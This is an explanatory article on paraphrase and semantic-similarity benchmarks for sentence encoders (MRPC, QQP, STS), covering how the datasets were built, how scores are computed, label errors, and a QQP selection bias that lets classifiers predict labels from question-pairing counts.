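# Paraphrase and semantic-similarity benchmarks for sentence encoders: MRPC, QQP, STS and what they measure

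## What are these benchmarks, and how is a sentence encoder scored on them?

Paraphrase and semantic-similarity benchmarks are collections of sentence pairs that people have judged for closeness in meaning. Researchers run a system on the same pairs and measure how closely its output matches the human judgments. The best-known English collections are the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), Quora Question Pairs (QQP) and the Semantic Textual Similarity (STS) datasets. Researchers have long used them to rank sentence encoders. These models turn a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers, typically several hundred) so that a computer can compare sentences by arithmetic.

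Paraphrase identification, one of the two tasks these benchmarks cover, is a yes/no decision on whether two sentences have the same meaning. MRPC and QQP both take this form. *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) gives an example pair from MRPC: "The procedure is generally performed in the second or third trimester" and "The technique is used during the second and, occasionally, third trimester of pregnancy." The pair is labeled "paraphrase", even though only the second sentence has the word "occasionally".

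Semantic textual similarity (STS) benchmarks rate how close two sentences are in meaning, from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent). In the 2014 STS set, "Liquid ammonia leak kills 15 in Shanghai" and "Liquid ammonia leak kills at least 15 in Shanghai" score 4.6.

| Dataset | Year | Where the sentences come from | Pairs | Label | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 2005 | online news | 3,700 training, 1,700 test | paraphrase or not | accuracy and F1 |
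| QQP | 2017 | questions on the website Quora | 364,000 training, 391,000 test | same meaning or not | accuracy and F1 |
| STS Benchmark (STS-B) | 2017 | news, captions, forums | 5,749 training, 1,500 development, 1,379 test | score from 0 to 5 | Pearson or Spearman correlation |

The rounded counts for MRPC and QQP come from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) and exclude the development pairs. STS-B is a selection from the STS sets that SemEval, a yearly series of shared tasks in language processing, produced each year from 2012 to 2017.

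### Encoders and pair classifiers

A sentence encoder converts each sentence into a vector without access to the sentence it will be compared with. Usually a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, produces a vector for every word or word fragment, and a pooling step (often a plain average) combines these into one vector for the sentence. A pair classifier, or cross-encoder, instead takes both sentences as a single input and outputs a label or score for the pair. It can compare the sentences word by word, but it produces no separate vector for either.

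An encoder is much faster than a pair classifier at finding similar sentences. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) calculates the difference for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 runs of a pair classifier, or about 65 hours on one graphics processor. An encoder needs 10,000 runs, which take about five seconds, and comparing the vectors adds a hundredth of a second. Matching a single new question against the 40 million already on Quora would take the pair classifier more than 50 hours.

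The pair classifier can be more accurate than the encoder. Reimers and Gurevych trained both kinds of model on STS-B, and they scored about the same, with 84.30 for the pair classifier and 84.67 for the encoder (Spearman correlation times 100). When the models were first trained on natural language inference data (sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither), the pair classifier scored 88.33 and the encoder 85.35. Reimers and Gurevych also tested both on a collection of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. When training covered all three topics, the two models scored within a point of each other. On a topic absent from training, the pair classifier scored 57.23 and the encoder 50.65. A likely reason is that the encoder has to place each sentence in the vector space without seeing the sentence it will be compared with, which is harder on an unfamiliar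 subject.

All of this bears on how to read a published MRPC or QQP score, because the number may describe quite different machinery. One team trains a pair classifier on the dataset's own training pairs. Another encodes the sentences, freezes the vectors and trains a small classifier on top of them. Conneau and Kiela give that small classifier the two vectors u and v together with their element-wise differences |u − v| and products u∗v. A third team trains nothing on the dataset and simply sets a cut-off on the similarity between the vectors. **These scores are not comparable, even when they carry the same dataset name and the same metric.**

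BERT's own averaged vectors show how much the set-up matters. Compared by cosine similarity on seven STS sets, they averaged 54.81 in the tests by Reimers and Gurevych, below the 61.32 of averaged GloVe vectors, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. With a trained classifier on top, over seven classification tasks, the order flipped: 84.94 for BERT and 81.52 for GloVe. The explanation the two authors give is that cosine similarity treats every dimension of the vector alike, while a trained classifier can give useful dimensions more weight. (MRPC was one of the seven classification tasks, and there BERT's vectors still trailed, 69.45 to 72.87, so the classifier does not rescue them everywhere.)

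Scores vary between papers even when the set-up is nominally the same. For InferSent, an encoder from 2017, Conneau and Kiela report an MRPC accuracy of 76.2, Reimers and Gurevych report 75.77, and Wang and colleagues report 74.1, all using a classifier on frozen vectors. A one-point difference between encoders from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### From vectors to a score

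When nobody trains a classifier on top, scoring starts with the cosine similarity of the two sentence vectors u and v:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two sentence vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths do not affect it.

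For STS the next step is to correlate the cosines with the human scores. Write a for the amount by which a pair's cosine lies above the average cosine, and b for the amount by which its human score lies above the average human score (either can be negative). Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

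Put ranks in place of the raw values, and the same formula gives Spearman's correlation. If there are no ties it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of pairs and d is the gap between a pair's rank by human score and its rank by cosine. Here is a made-up test with four pairs:

| Pair | Human score | Cosine | Human rank | Cosine rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
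| A | 5 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3.8 | 0.80 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0.86 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 2, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8, which most papers would print as 80. Pearson's r for the same numbers is 0.83.

Suppose a second encoder gives the four pairs cosines of 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.96. The order is unchanged, so the Spearman correlation is still 0.8, because it doesn't depend on the absolute size of the cosines. But a search engine that treated everything above 0.9 as a match would accept all four pairs, including the nearly unrelated pair D. Easy pairs also raise the correlation. Without pair D, which both encoders rank correctly, it falls to 0.5.

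Spearman's correlation compares ranks, so a curved relationship between human scores and cosines doesn't lower it as long as one rises with the other, and extreme values affect it less than they affect Pearson's r. In *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*, Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019) point out that a single outlier can hide an association when it is measured with Pearson's r, whereas Spearman's correlation uses only the outlier's rank. *SNCSE* (2022), a paper on training encoders, justifies ranks by the mismatch in range between human scores and cosines, but that cannot be the whole reason, since stretching or shifting a scale leaves Pearson's r unchanged too.

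For a yes/no dataset the cosine needs a threshold, above which a pair counts as a paraphrase. Accuracy is then the share of correct decisions. Precision is the share of predicted paraphrases that really are paraphrases, recall is the share of real paraphrases that the system finds, and F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

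If A and B are the true paraphrases, the first encoder accepts A, B and C at a threshold of 0.5, which gives an accuracy of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.8. At a threshold of 0.9, it accepts only A. Accuracy stays at 0.75, but F1 drops to 0.67.

Average precision needs no threshold. It is the mean of the precision values at each true paraphrase when the pairs are sorted by cosine from highest to lowest. In the example the order is A, C, B, D, with true paraphrases in positions one and three, so the result is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. Like Spearman's correlation, it depends only on the order of the pairs. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) uses it as the main metric for paraphrase and duplicate pairs. The paper also computes accuracy and F1 at whichever threshold works best. This is generous, because a real application has to fix its threshold before the answers are known.

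F1 became customary because the labels are imbalanced. According to Wang and colleagues, 68% of MRPC pairs are paraphrases and 63% of QQP pairs are not. F1 corrects for this on QQP, where a system that always answers "no" would have an accuracy of 63% but an F1 of zero. On MRPC, however, F1 can make a poor system look good, because always answering "yes" gives a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 1, and so an F1 of about 0.81. Conneau and Kiela measured about the same F1, 0.810, for a simple classifier on averaged GloVe vectors. Its accuracy was 72.7%, a little better than the 68% from always answering "yes".

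### How the datasets came into general use

SentEval, a 2018 toolkit by Conneau and Kiela, combined the tests that papers on sentence encoders already tended to share. It uses a trained classifier on top of the sentence vectors for MRPC, and plain cosine similarity between the vectors for the STS sets of 2012 to 2016.

GLUE followed within weeks. It combines nine language tasks, including MRPC, QQP and STS-B, with an online leaderboard and, for some tasks, private test labels. SentEval accepts only sentence encoders, but Wang and colleagues deliberately opened GLUE to any model that can process a pair of sentences, and pair classifiers soon dominated its leaderboard. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the best average score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by May 2019, and estimates human performance at 87.1. Most of the well-known MRPC and QQP scores come from pair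 classifiers, so they are weak evidence about sentence encoders.

MTEB (2022) returned the focus to encoders and tested them on 58 datasets across eight kinds of task, because Muennighoff and colleagues considered STS alone too narrow. Its English part has ten STS sets. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) lists MTEB's Quora question dataset under retrieval, as a search for duplicates, and does not list MRPC under pair classification.

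The protocol that made STS the standard test for encoders came between GLUE and MTEB. Reimers and Gurevych trained Sentence-BERT, an encoder built from BERT, on natural language inference data, then tested it without any STS training. They encoded each sentence, took the cosine similarity of each pair, and computed Spearman's correlation between the cosines and the human scores, multiplied by 100. They averaged the results over seven sets: STS 2012 to 2016, STS-B, and the relatedness part of the SICK dataset. Sentence-BERT reached 74.89, twenty points above BERT's averaged vectors.

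They argued for the protocol on practical grounds. Earlier systems often trained a regression model to turn two vectors into a similarity score, and such a model has to run on every pair, which is the computation that encoders are meant to avoid. They also thought that retraining BERT itself was a better approach to new classification tasks like those in SentEval. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) adopted the same setting and took STS as its main result, on the grounds that the main goal of sentence vectors is to bring similar sentences together. Others followed, including *SCD* (2022), which uses STS as the main comparison and includes the classification tasks only "for reference".

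People usually call this test "unsupervised" because the encoder has not trained on STS scores, though it may have trained on other human labels, as Sentence-BERT did on hundreds of thousands of them. Researchers also sometimes use STS data to tune an encoder. For example, Gao and colleagues used the STS-B development set to choose their training settings and to decide which version of each model to keep.

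Not everyone who adopted the protocol ran it the same way. Each yearly STS set consists of several subsets, such as headlines or forum posts. Researchers can pool all the pairs into a single ranking, or compute a correlation for each subset and average the results. Gao and colleagues found three ways of combining subsets across nine earlier papers, and most papers did not report which they had used. One version of BERT-whitening, a method that adjusts BERT's vectors after training, scored 64.26 with pooling and 69.19 with a weighted average. That difference is larger than the 4.2 points by which SimCSE beat the previous best encoder trained without labels. Pooling probably lowers the score of an encoder whose cosines run higher on headlines than on forum posts, because it ranks pairs from both subsets together.

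Differences in evaluation code can still affect the scores of newer models. *ReverseEOL* (2026), on extracting sentence vectors from large language models, still uses the same seven STS datasets, cosine similarity and Spearman's correlation. It avoids the STS code in MTEB because that implementation and the one it uses "would lead to inconsistent results".

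## How were the MRPC sentence pairs found, and what did its raters count as a paraphrase?

MRPC grew out of a search by Microsoft researchers for data to train systems that reword sentences. They planned to treat rewording as translation from English into English. Translation systems learn from large collections of sentences paired with their translations, but people rarely write the same thing twice in one language. News is a partial exception, because many outlets report the same event at about the same time.

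Dolan, Quirk and Brockett (2004), in *Unsupervised Construction of Large Paraphrase Corpora*, tried two ways of pairing sentences from articles about the same event. One used edit distance, the number of word changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. It found clean pairs with only small differences, such as "The leading indicators measure the economy" and "The leading index measures the economy". The other paired the opening sentences of different articles, since journalists usually summarize a story at the top. In a sample of 100 pairs from each method, reordered words or phrases appeared an average of 0.41 times per pair among the opening sentences and 0.02 times among the edit-distance pairs.

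Pairing opening sentences also brought in more noise. Two raters accepted only 26.3% of a sample of 448 pairs as paraphrases and considered about 40% unrelated. In one mismatch, one article opened with a man who should have spent the previous day performing brain surgery, and the other with a brain surgeon who was off work after a dispute over a bowl of soup.

### From 13 million pairs to 5,801

MRPC draws on both methods. Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, started from two years of online news in 32,408 clusters, each on one story, and narrowed the pairs down in stages:

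| Stage | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same cluster, and either at most 20 word edits apart or both among the first three sentences of their articles | 13,127,938 |
| Known author, 5 to 40 words each, similar length, at least three shared words, at least 8 edits apart | 49,375 |
| Accepted by an automatic classifier | 20,574 |
| Random sample for human judging | 5,801 |

Much of the drop to 49,375 pairs came from rules about sources rather than about meaning. The researchers kept only sentences whose author and copyright holder they could identify, which left 61,618 articles. They also took no more than one sentence from any article, according to the dataset's download page (Microsoft, 2005).

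The remaining filters affect which kinds of paraphrase can appear. The shorter sentence must have at least two thirds as many words as the longer one, so a 30-word sentence cannot be paired with one of fewer than 20 words. This removes most paraphrases that condense the original.

The three-shared-words rule excludes every paraphrase that uses entirely different words. Dolan and colleagues had already lost good pairs to a similar filter in 2004, including this one: "There was no chance it would endanger our planet, astronomers said" and "NASA emphasized that there was never danger of a collision." That pair would also fail the MRPC rule, because the sentences share only "there" and "was".

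The minimum of 8 edits works in the opposite direction. It removes pairs that differ only by a typing error, a British spelling or an editor's small change. Dolan and Brockett describe the count as a "bag-of-words" distance: list the different words in each sentence alphabetically, then count the insertions and deletions that turn one list into the other. Word order plays no part, so two sentences with the same words in a different order are zero edits apart and drop out, whether or not they mean the same. (A footnote in the same paper describes the filter as ordinary edit distance, in which order does count. One of the paper's own examples, the Prince pair below, differs by only three words, so the researchers cannot have applied the bag-of-words rule exactly as the main text describes it.)

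The classifier was a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes from labeled examples. It used mainly word-based features: sentence length, shared words, edit distance, and lists of related words such as "orbit" and "orbital" or "operation" and "procedure". *Support Vector Machines for Paraphrase Identification and Corpus Construction* (Brockett and Dolan, 2005) describes the training data. Two annotators labeled 10,000 pairs from other news clusters, using a stricter rule than the MRPC raters later used. A pair counted as a non-paraphrase if one sentence had a clause with no counterpart in the other, or if the annotators disagreed. This left 2,968 pairs labeled as paraphrases.

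Dolan and Brockett then set the classifier to accept too many pairs, because they wanted "plausible 'near-miss' negative examples" as well as paraphrases. Every negative in MRPC is therefore a pair that a word-matching classifier accepted as a possible paraphrase. This makes the negatives harder to classify than random pairs, but it also means MRPC hardly tests whether a system can reject unrelated sentences, which is most of what a search engine has to do.

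For *ETPC*, Kovatchev, Martí and Salamó (2018) had linguists mark how the two sentences differ in each of the 1,901 negative pairs. In 65.5% of the pairs, one sentence had content that the other lacked. In 22.5%, a name, date or similar detail differed. Only 13.7% were so different that the linguists could not single out a cause. A typical pair that falls just short of being a paraphrase is "The loonie, meanwhile, continued to slip in early trading Friday" and "The loonie, meanwhile, was on the rise again early Thursday" (the loonie is the Canadian dollar).

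### What counted as "equivalent"

Two raters from a contractor, the Butler Hill Group, judged each pair independently, and a third settled disagreements. They found 3,900 of the 5,801 pairs, or 67%, "semantically equivalent". The raters' main instruction was to use their best judgment on whether the sentences, at a high level, "mean the same thing".

The raters' standard was looser than bidirectional entailment, the strict definition of a paraphrase, which requires each sentence to follow from the other. Dolan and Brockett say that most of their positive pairs show "mostly bidirectional entailments", with some information missing from one sentence or different in the other. For example, both raters accepted a pair reporting that Charles O. Prince had been chosen to succeed Mr. Weill. Only the longer sentence calls Prince a "longtime confidant" of Weill, so it does not follow from the shorter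 one. The sentences in another paraphrase pair from the paper differ more. One says that David Gest sued his estranged wife, Liza Minnelli, alleging that she beat him when she was drunk. The other does not name Gest, and adds that he said she threw a lamp at him.

Dolan and Brockett relaxed the rule because the strict definition would have limited the dataset to pairs that are almost identical word for word. In one such pair, the euro reaches its "highest price since its January 1999 launch" in one sentence and its "highest level since its launch in January 1999" in the other. News agencies produce many of these pairs by lightly editing one another's copy, but Dolan and Brockett wanted more interesting rewordings, which in their data nearly always came with some difference in content.

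In *ParaTag*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured how far the labels are from the strict definition by asking annotators to highlight every phrase that the other sentence did not paraphrase. Of 1,604 MRPC pairs labelled as paraphrases, 90% had at least one such phrase. For example, in a pair about a Linux kernel release, one sentence mentions "most customers" and the other "major Linux distributors".

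An automatic check found far fewer problems. Klemen and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Extracting and filtering paraphrases by bridging natural language inference and paraphrasing*, ran the positive pairs through a paraphrase classifier with the two sentences swapped and flagged the pairs it now rejected. Their larger model flagged 213 of the 3,900 positives, and a manual check confirmed 86% of the flagged pairs as false paraphrases. The gap between 5% and 90% is to be expected, because a classifier trained on loose labels will mostly accept loose paraphrases in either order. The lower figure therefore doesn't show how many strict paraphrases MRPC contains.

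The raters did not see all of the text that was later released. Dolan and Brockett replaced several kinds of detail with generic tags, so that "Tuesday" became a tag for a day and "$10,000" a tag for money, and restored the original words before release. Liu and Soh (2022), in *Towards Better Characterization of Paraphrases*, attribute some of the oddest labels to this masking. In one pair labeled a paraphrase, a stock rises $2.11 to $21.51 in one sentence and $1.63 to $21.03 in the other. Liu and Soh count at least one mismatched name, quantity or similar detail in 3,016 of the 3,900 pairs labeled paraphrases (77%), although that includes details that one sentence omits.

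In a negative pair quoted by Kovatchev and colleagues, one sentence has Microsoft shares falling 5 percent to $27.45 before the market opens, and the other has them falling 4.7 percent to $27.54 in after-hours trading. These figures are closer than those in the positive pair. But with the figures hidden, the Microsoft sentences still differ in the time of trading, which may be why the raters rejected them. The released text includes the figures, so a system that rejects the positive pair because $2.11 differs from $1.63 is marked wrong.

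The raters also had to treat a pronoun or a short description as equivalent to the full name it stood for, so they could match "SCC argued" with "The company also argued", and "this possibility" with "a non-aggression treaty". The sentences themselves don't show that the paired terms refer to the same thing. An encoder has even less information than the raters had, because it processes each sentence separately.

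### Why more precise instructions made agreement worse

The two raters agreed on 84% of pairs on average. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. If each rater says "equivalent" 67% of the time, p<sub>e</sub> is 0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.64. The reported value is 0.62, which Dolan and Brockett call good, but low enough to show how difficult the task is. The first two raters disagreed on 16% of the pairs, so a third rater's vote decided the label of roughly 930 pairs.

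Dolan and Brockett tried giving the raters more precise instructions, but agreement fell every time. A checkbox for "one sentence fully entails the other" frustrated the raters and slowed them down. Lists of grammatical changes that should not count against equivalence made agreement collapse in most cases. Even after hundreds of judgments, the raters themselves could suggest few rules that helped, one of them on how to treat pronouns. Dolan and Brockett concluded that sentence pairs differ so much that common sense has to come before formal guidelines.

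This may be because people share a sense of when two sentences are close enough, and rules interfere with it. Or the vague question may have hidden disagreements that a precise one exposed. The paper gives no agreement figures for the failed versions, so it is unclear which explanation is right. Either way, **the MRPC label records a few raters' judgment of how much difference is acceptable, and nobody managed to define that threshold in writing.** Work by Kovatchev and colleagues supports this. They found that added or missing content was the most common reason for a negative label, and also the most common difference in the positive pairs.

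Paraphrase annotators often disagree even when they have extensive manuals, as *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) notes in a review of earlier work. Still, the annotators who highlighted unmatched phrases in MRPC pairs for Wang, Xu and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.61. That figure is for single words, so it is not directly comparable with 0.62 for whole pairs, but it suggests that people can apply a strict criterion when they are asked to mark differences rather than judge how much they matter.

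If only the labels show where the raters drew the line between paraphrase and non-paraphrase, a system has to learn it from examples, and there is some evidence that this happens. Nangia and Bowman had five crowd workers label each test pair and took the majority vote. BERT outscored the workers when trained on the full MRPC training set, but scored below them when trained on only 1,000 or 500 examples. Nangia and Bowman's explanation is that imprecise guidelines held the workers back, while BERT had thousands of examples to learn from. If so, a high MRPC score partly reflects knowledge of the raters' habits.

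### The authors' cautions, and the standard split

Dolan and Brockett were frank about the limits of their dataset. They cite a measurement by other researchers that put the mean lexical overlap at 0.7, which they considered relatively high, and they accept that the corpus is far from a neutral sample of paraphrases. The pairs that the filters excluded are, they write, "in many ways" the most interesting of all. (How much of a score a system can earn from overlap alone is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

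They also thought MRPC might be unsuitable for direct use as training data and expected it to serve mainly for evaluation. Brockett and Dolan had tested it as training data by training one support vector machine on the 10,000 strictly labeled pairs and another on MRPC's training part. Each selected paraphrases from news data, and they measured how often alignment software matched the wrong words in the selected pairs. For words that were not identical, the error rate was 24.7% with the strict pairs and 28.3% with MRPC. The smaller size of MRPC's training part may account for some of the difference, but Brockett and Dolan mainly attribute it to the earlier classifier that chose the MRPC pairs, because a new classifier trained on those pairs inherits its biases. GLUE nevertheless used MRPC for training as well as testing.

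The standard split has 4,076 training pairs and 1,725 test pairs, for a total of 5,801. Liu and Soh give these counts, and the data loader in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has the same ones. The original split has no development set, so researchers take one from the training pairs. Klemen and Robnik-Šikonja used 1,000 pairs for theirs.

Brockett and Dolan count 2,753 paraphrases in the training set, which leaves 1,147 in the test set. Always answering "yes" therefore scores 66.5% on the test set, slightly less than the 68% from Wang and colleagues. Because the test set has only 1,725 pairs, sampling alone gives an accuracy of 75% a standard error of about one percentage point.

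## How were Quora's question pairs chosen, and what does the choice give away?

Quora Question Pairs (QQP) is about 70 times the size of MRPC. It grew out of Quora's wish to have a single page for each logically distinct question on its question-and-answer site, so that readers find all the answers together and writers reach more readers. When Quora released the data in 2017, it gave the example of "What is the most populous state in the USA?" and a reworded version that asks where in the country the most people live, by state. The two should share a page.

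Quora counts two questions as duplicates if they have the same intent. Slides from a 2017 Quora conference talk give the goal as a "single canonical question per intent". Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies*, take this to mean that the same response would answer both questions. This test replaces bidirectional entailment, which does not apply to questions in the ordinary way because they are neither true nor false.

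Explosion (2017), the company that makes the language-processing library spaCy, published several pairs soon after the release. "How do you get deleted Instagram chats?" and "How can I view deleted Instagram dms?" are duplicates. "What's causing someone to be jealous?" and "What can I do to avoid being jealous of someone?" are not, because an explanation of jealousy isn't advice on avoiding it.

Sharma, Graesser and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset*, count 404,290 labeled pairs, of which 149,263 (36.9%) are duplicates. The pairs contain 537,933 different questions. Most of these appear only once, but 111,780 appear in more than one pair, and one appears 158 times. (The paper's text gives the share of questions that appear more than once as 79%, but its counts work out to 21%.) GLUE uses about 40,000 of the labeled pairs for development,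 the rest for training, and additional pairs for testing.

Quora warned when it published the data that its original sampling method had produced far more duplicates than non-duplicates, so it had added more non-duplicates. Some of these were pairs of "related questions", which cover similar topics but ask different things. Quora also warned that the questions do not represent what people ask on the site, partly because of the sampling and partly because it had removed some questions, such as those with extremely long details.

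The 37% share of duplicates therefore comes from how Quora built the dataset. Almost all pairs drawn at random from the site would be non-duplicates, so a similarity threshold that gives the best accuracy on QQP would probably return too many false matches in a live search.

### How many labels are wrong?

The description of Quora's competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, says that human experts labeled the pairs, but it also warns that the labels are "inherently subjective" and not 100% accurate. It calls them a reasonable consensus on the whole, though often not for individual pairs. NodePit's *JKISeason3-30* reproduces the description.

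Sharma and colleagues found some odd labels when they examined their models' errors. "What bird is this?" and "What is this bird?" are labelled "non-duplicate", as are "Is there any difference between Pepsi and Coca-Cola?" and "Whats the difference between Pepsi and Coca-Cola?" The bird label looks like a mistake, but the Pepsi label is defensible because "yes" answers only the first question.

Chen and colleagues searched automatically for contradictory labels. If A is a duplicate of B, and B of C, then A and C should be duplicates too. They found only 90 pairs in the whole dataset that were labeled "non-duplicate" even though a chain of duplicates connected the two questions. This count is a weak lower bound on the number of errors, because the check works only where such a chain exists.

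They then changed all 90 labels to "duplicate". That seems right for "How can I know who unfollowed me on Instagram?" and "How do I know if someone unfollowed me on Instagram?" But the list also contains "When do people usually get married?" and "Why do people get married?", where the original label of "not duplicate" was correct. Either one of the duplicate labels in the chain is wrong, or the meaning shifted a little at each step.

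Le, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Quora Question Pair Dataset for Question Similarity Task*, looked for pairs wrongly labeled as duplicates. They trained a BERT-based pair classifier on QQP and added a rule that compares the people, places and organizations named in the two questions. In the development set, both the classifier and the rule rejected 182 pairs labeled "duplicate". Le and colleagues mixed these with 90 pairs that were labeled "duplicate" and that both methods accepted, removed the labels, and gave the whole set to five crowd workers. The workers' majority vote overturned 150 of the 182 suspicious labels. In two blocks of training data, workers overturned another 709 of 852 such labels.

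One of the errors was "How do I get Mac Donalds franchise?" paired with "How do I get INOX Franchise?" (INOX is an Indian cinema chain). Yet Explosion printed a pair of questions about the best digital marketing institute, one about Bangalore and the other about Pune, that is labelled "non-duplicate". QQP therefore has opposite labels for the same kind of difference.

The workers overturned more than 80% of the suspicious labels, but the classifier and the rule had selected those pairs as likely mistakes, so this is not QQP's overall error rate. The 709 overturned labels are about 1% of all the pairs in those two blocks, which is a better minimum for the error rate. Le and colleagues then automatically changed 22,460 training labels, or 6% of the training set. But their procedure also adopted the classifier's label whenever the names in the two questions did not conflict. At the rate found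 in the two blocks, the classifier and the rule would both reject only about 4,300 pairs in the full training set, so most of the 22,460 changes were of kinds that the workers had not checked. None of these studies relabeled a random sample, which is needed to estimate an overall error rate.

### Predicting the label without the text

Quora's choice of pairs created a more systematic problem than the noise from wrong labels. In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) showed that a classifier can predict most QQP labels without seeing the questions' wording, using only the list of which questions were paired. From this list they computed three numbers for each pair: how often the first question occurs in the dataset, how often the second occurs, and how many other questions are paired with both (their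 shared partners).

Take a dataset of six questions and six pairs: 1–2, 1–3, 1–5, 2–3, 2–4 and 2–6. Question 1 occurs three times and question 2 four times. Question 1's partners are 2, 3 and 5, and question 2's partners are 1, 3, 4 and 6, so they share one partner, question 3. The same counting for every pair gives:

| Pair | Occurrences of first question | Occurrences of second question | Shared partners |
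|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1–3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1–5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2–3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2–4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2–6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Pairs in QQP tend to be duplicates when both questions appear often in the dataset, and non-duplicates when one is common and the other rare. A classifier trained on this pattern would tend to label 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 as duplicates and the rest as non-duplicates.

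Zhang and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, on these numbers and tested them on about 10,000 QQP pairs, half of them duplicates. For comparison, they trained another random forest on 15 features of the wording, such as shared words and difference in length. They also quote an earlier result for an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sentence word by word.

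| What the classifier uses | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always the same answer) | 50.0 |
| Occurrences of the first question | 65.9 |
| Occurrences of the second question | 69.8 |
| Both occurrence counts | 74.8 |
| Shared partners only | 79.7 |
| All three numbers | 79.6 |
| 15 features of the wording | 68.2 |
| The full text (LSTM) | 82.6 |

A classifier that uses only three numbers, none of which carries information about meaning, scores within three points of a neural network that processes the text. Nearly all of their predictive power comes from the number of shared partners. On MRPC the same three numbers give 66.7%, against 66.5% for always answering "yes". One likely reason they help so little there is MRPC's limit of one sentence per article, which gave sentences few chances to recur.

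The counts come from the whole dataset, including the test pairs but not their labels. Competitors on Kaggle could therefore compute them, and Zhang and colleagues report that such features played a critical role in the contest. The counts would not help with a new question just typed into a search box. The concern is limited to models trained on QQP pairs, because an encoder that never trained on QQP cannot exploit the counts if researchers score it by cosine similarity alone.

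Such models normally receive only the text, but the text can reveal something similar when questions recur, as Sharma and colleagues' simplest models suggest. One was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for every word or phrase and turns the total into a probability. It had separate weights for the first and second question and no feature that combined the two, so it could not detect whether they shared a word. It could learn only that certain phrases tend to come with a certain label, but it still reached 80.8% accuracy with phrases of up to three words, on test data where 63.1% of the pairs were non-duplicates.

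That result came from a random split, in which a test question may also have appeared in training. Sharma and colleagues made another split in which the training and test data shared no questions. Their neural networks' accuracy dropped by about 10%, and the linear models barely beat the 63% from always answering "non-duplicate". Models that used only hand-made features, mostly comparisons such as the number of shared words, did equally well on both splits. Sharma and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in vocabulary between the training and test data. The models that did worse had probably also benefited from recognizing training questions in the random split, since a model with no way to compare the two questions did so well on it.

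### Why rare questions get lower scores

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the negative pairs Quora added made question frequency a clue to the label. If a "related question" was added only to make one negative pair, it appears once, while questions from the original sample recur, so a rare question suggests a negative pair. This would also explain the shared partners. Suppose the original method compared several similar questions with one another, giving the pairs A–B, A–C and B–C. The two questions in each pair then share a partner, whereas a question added for a single comparison has no other partner to share. This remains a hypothesis because Quora has not described its sampling in enough detail to check it.

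To test whether a text model picks up the pattern, Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM on QQP. The model encodes each question separately and passes both vectors to a small classifier. They then paired every distinct question in the training set with itself, which made 517,970 pairs for which the correct answer is always "duplicate". The two vectors in each pair are identical, so any variation in the score between pairs must come from the question itself.

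The model gave lower scores to questions that occurred only once in the training data. Overall, it classified 89.5% of the identical pairs as duplicates. The test does not rule out that rare questions also contain unusual words that the model handles poorly, but the errors go in the direction that the sampling pattern predicts.

### Reweighting the pairs

Zhang and colleagues proposed a correction that gives more weight to pairs that go against the pattern. It assumes an imagined neutral collection of pairs in which the occurrence and partner counts don't predict the label. For each pair drawn, the dataset's maker intends to get either a duplicate or a non-duplicate, and keeps the pair only if its label matches that intention. Because the counts influence which label the maker intends, they predict the label in the finished dataset.

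Consider all the pairs that have the same counts. Let π be the share of duplicates in the neutral collection, q the probability that the maker wants a duplicate, and p the share of duplicates among the pairs that end up in the dataset. The maker keeps a fraction πq of the pairs as duplicates and (1 − π)(1 − q) as non-duplicates, so

$$p = \frac{\pi q}{\pi q + (1-\pi)(1-q)}$$

A classifier trained on the counts can estimate p. Solving for q gives

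$$q = \frac{(1-\pi)\,p}{(1-\pi)\,p + \pi\,(1-p)}$$

A duplicate with these counts had probability q of getting into the dataset, and a non-duplicate had probability 1 − q. Weighting duplicates by 1/q and non-duplicates by 1/(1 − q) undoes the selection, because a pair with a one-in-ten chance of selection represents ten such pairs in the neutral collection.

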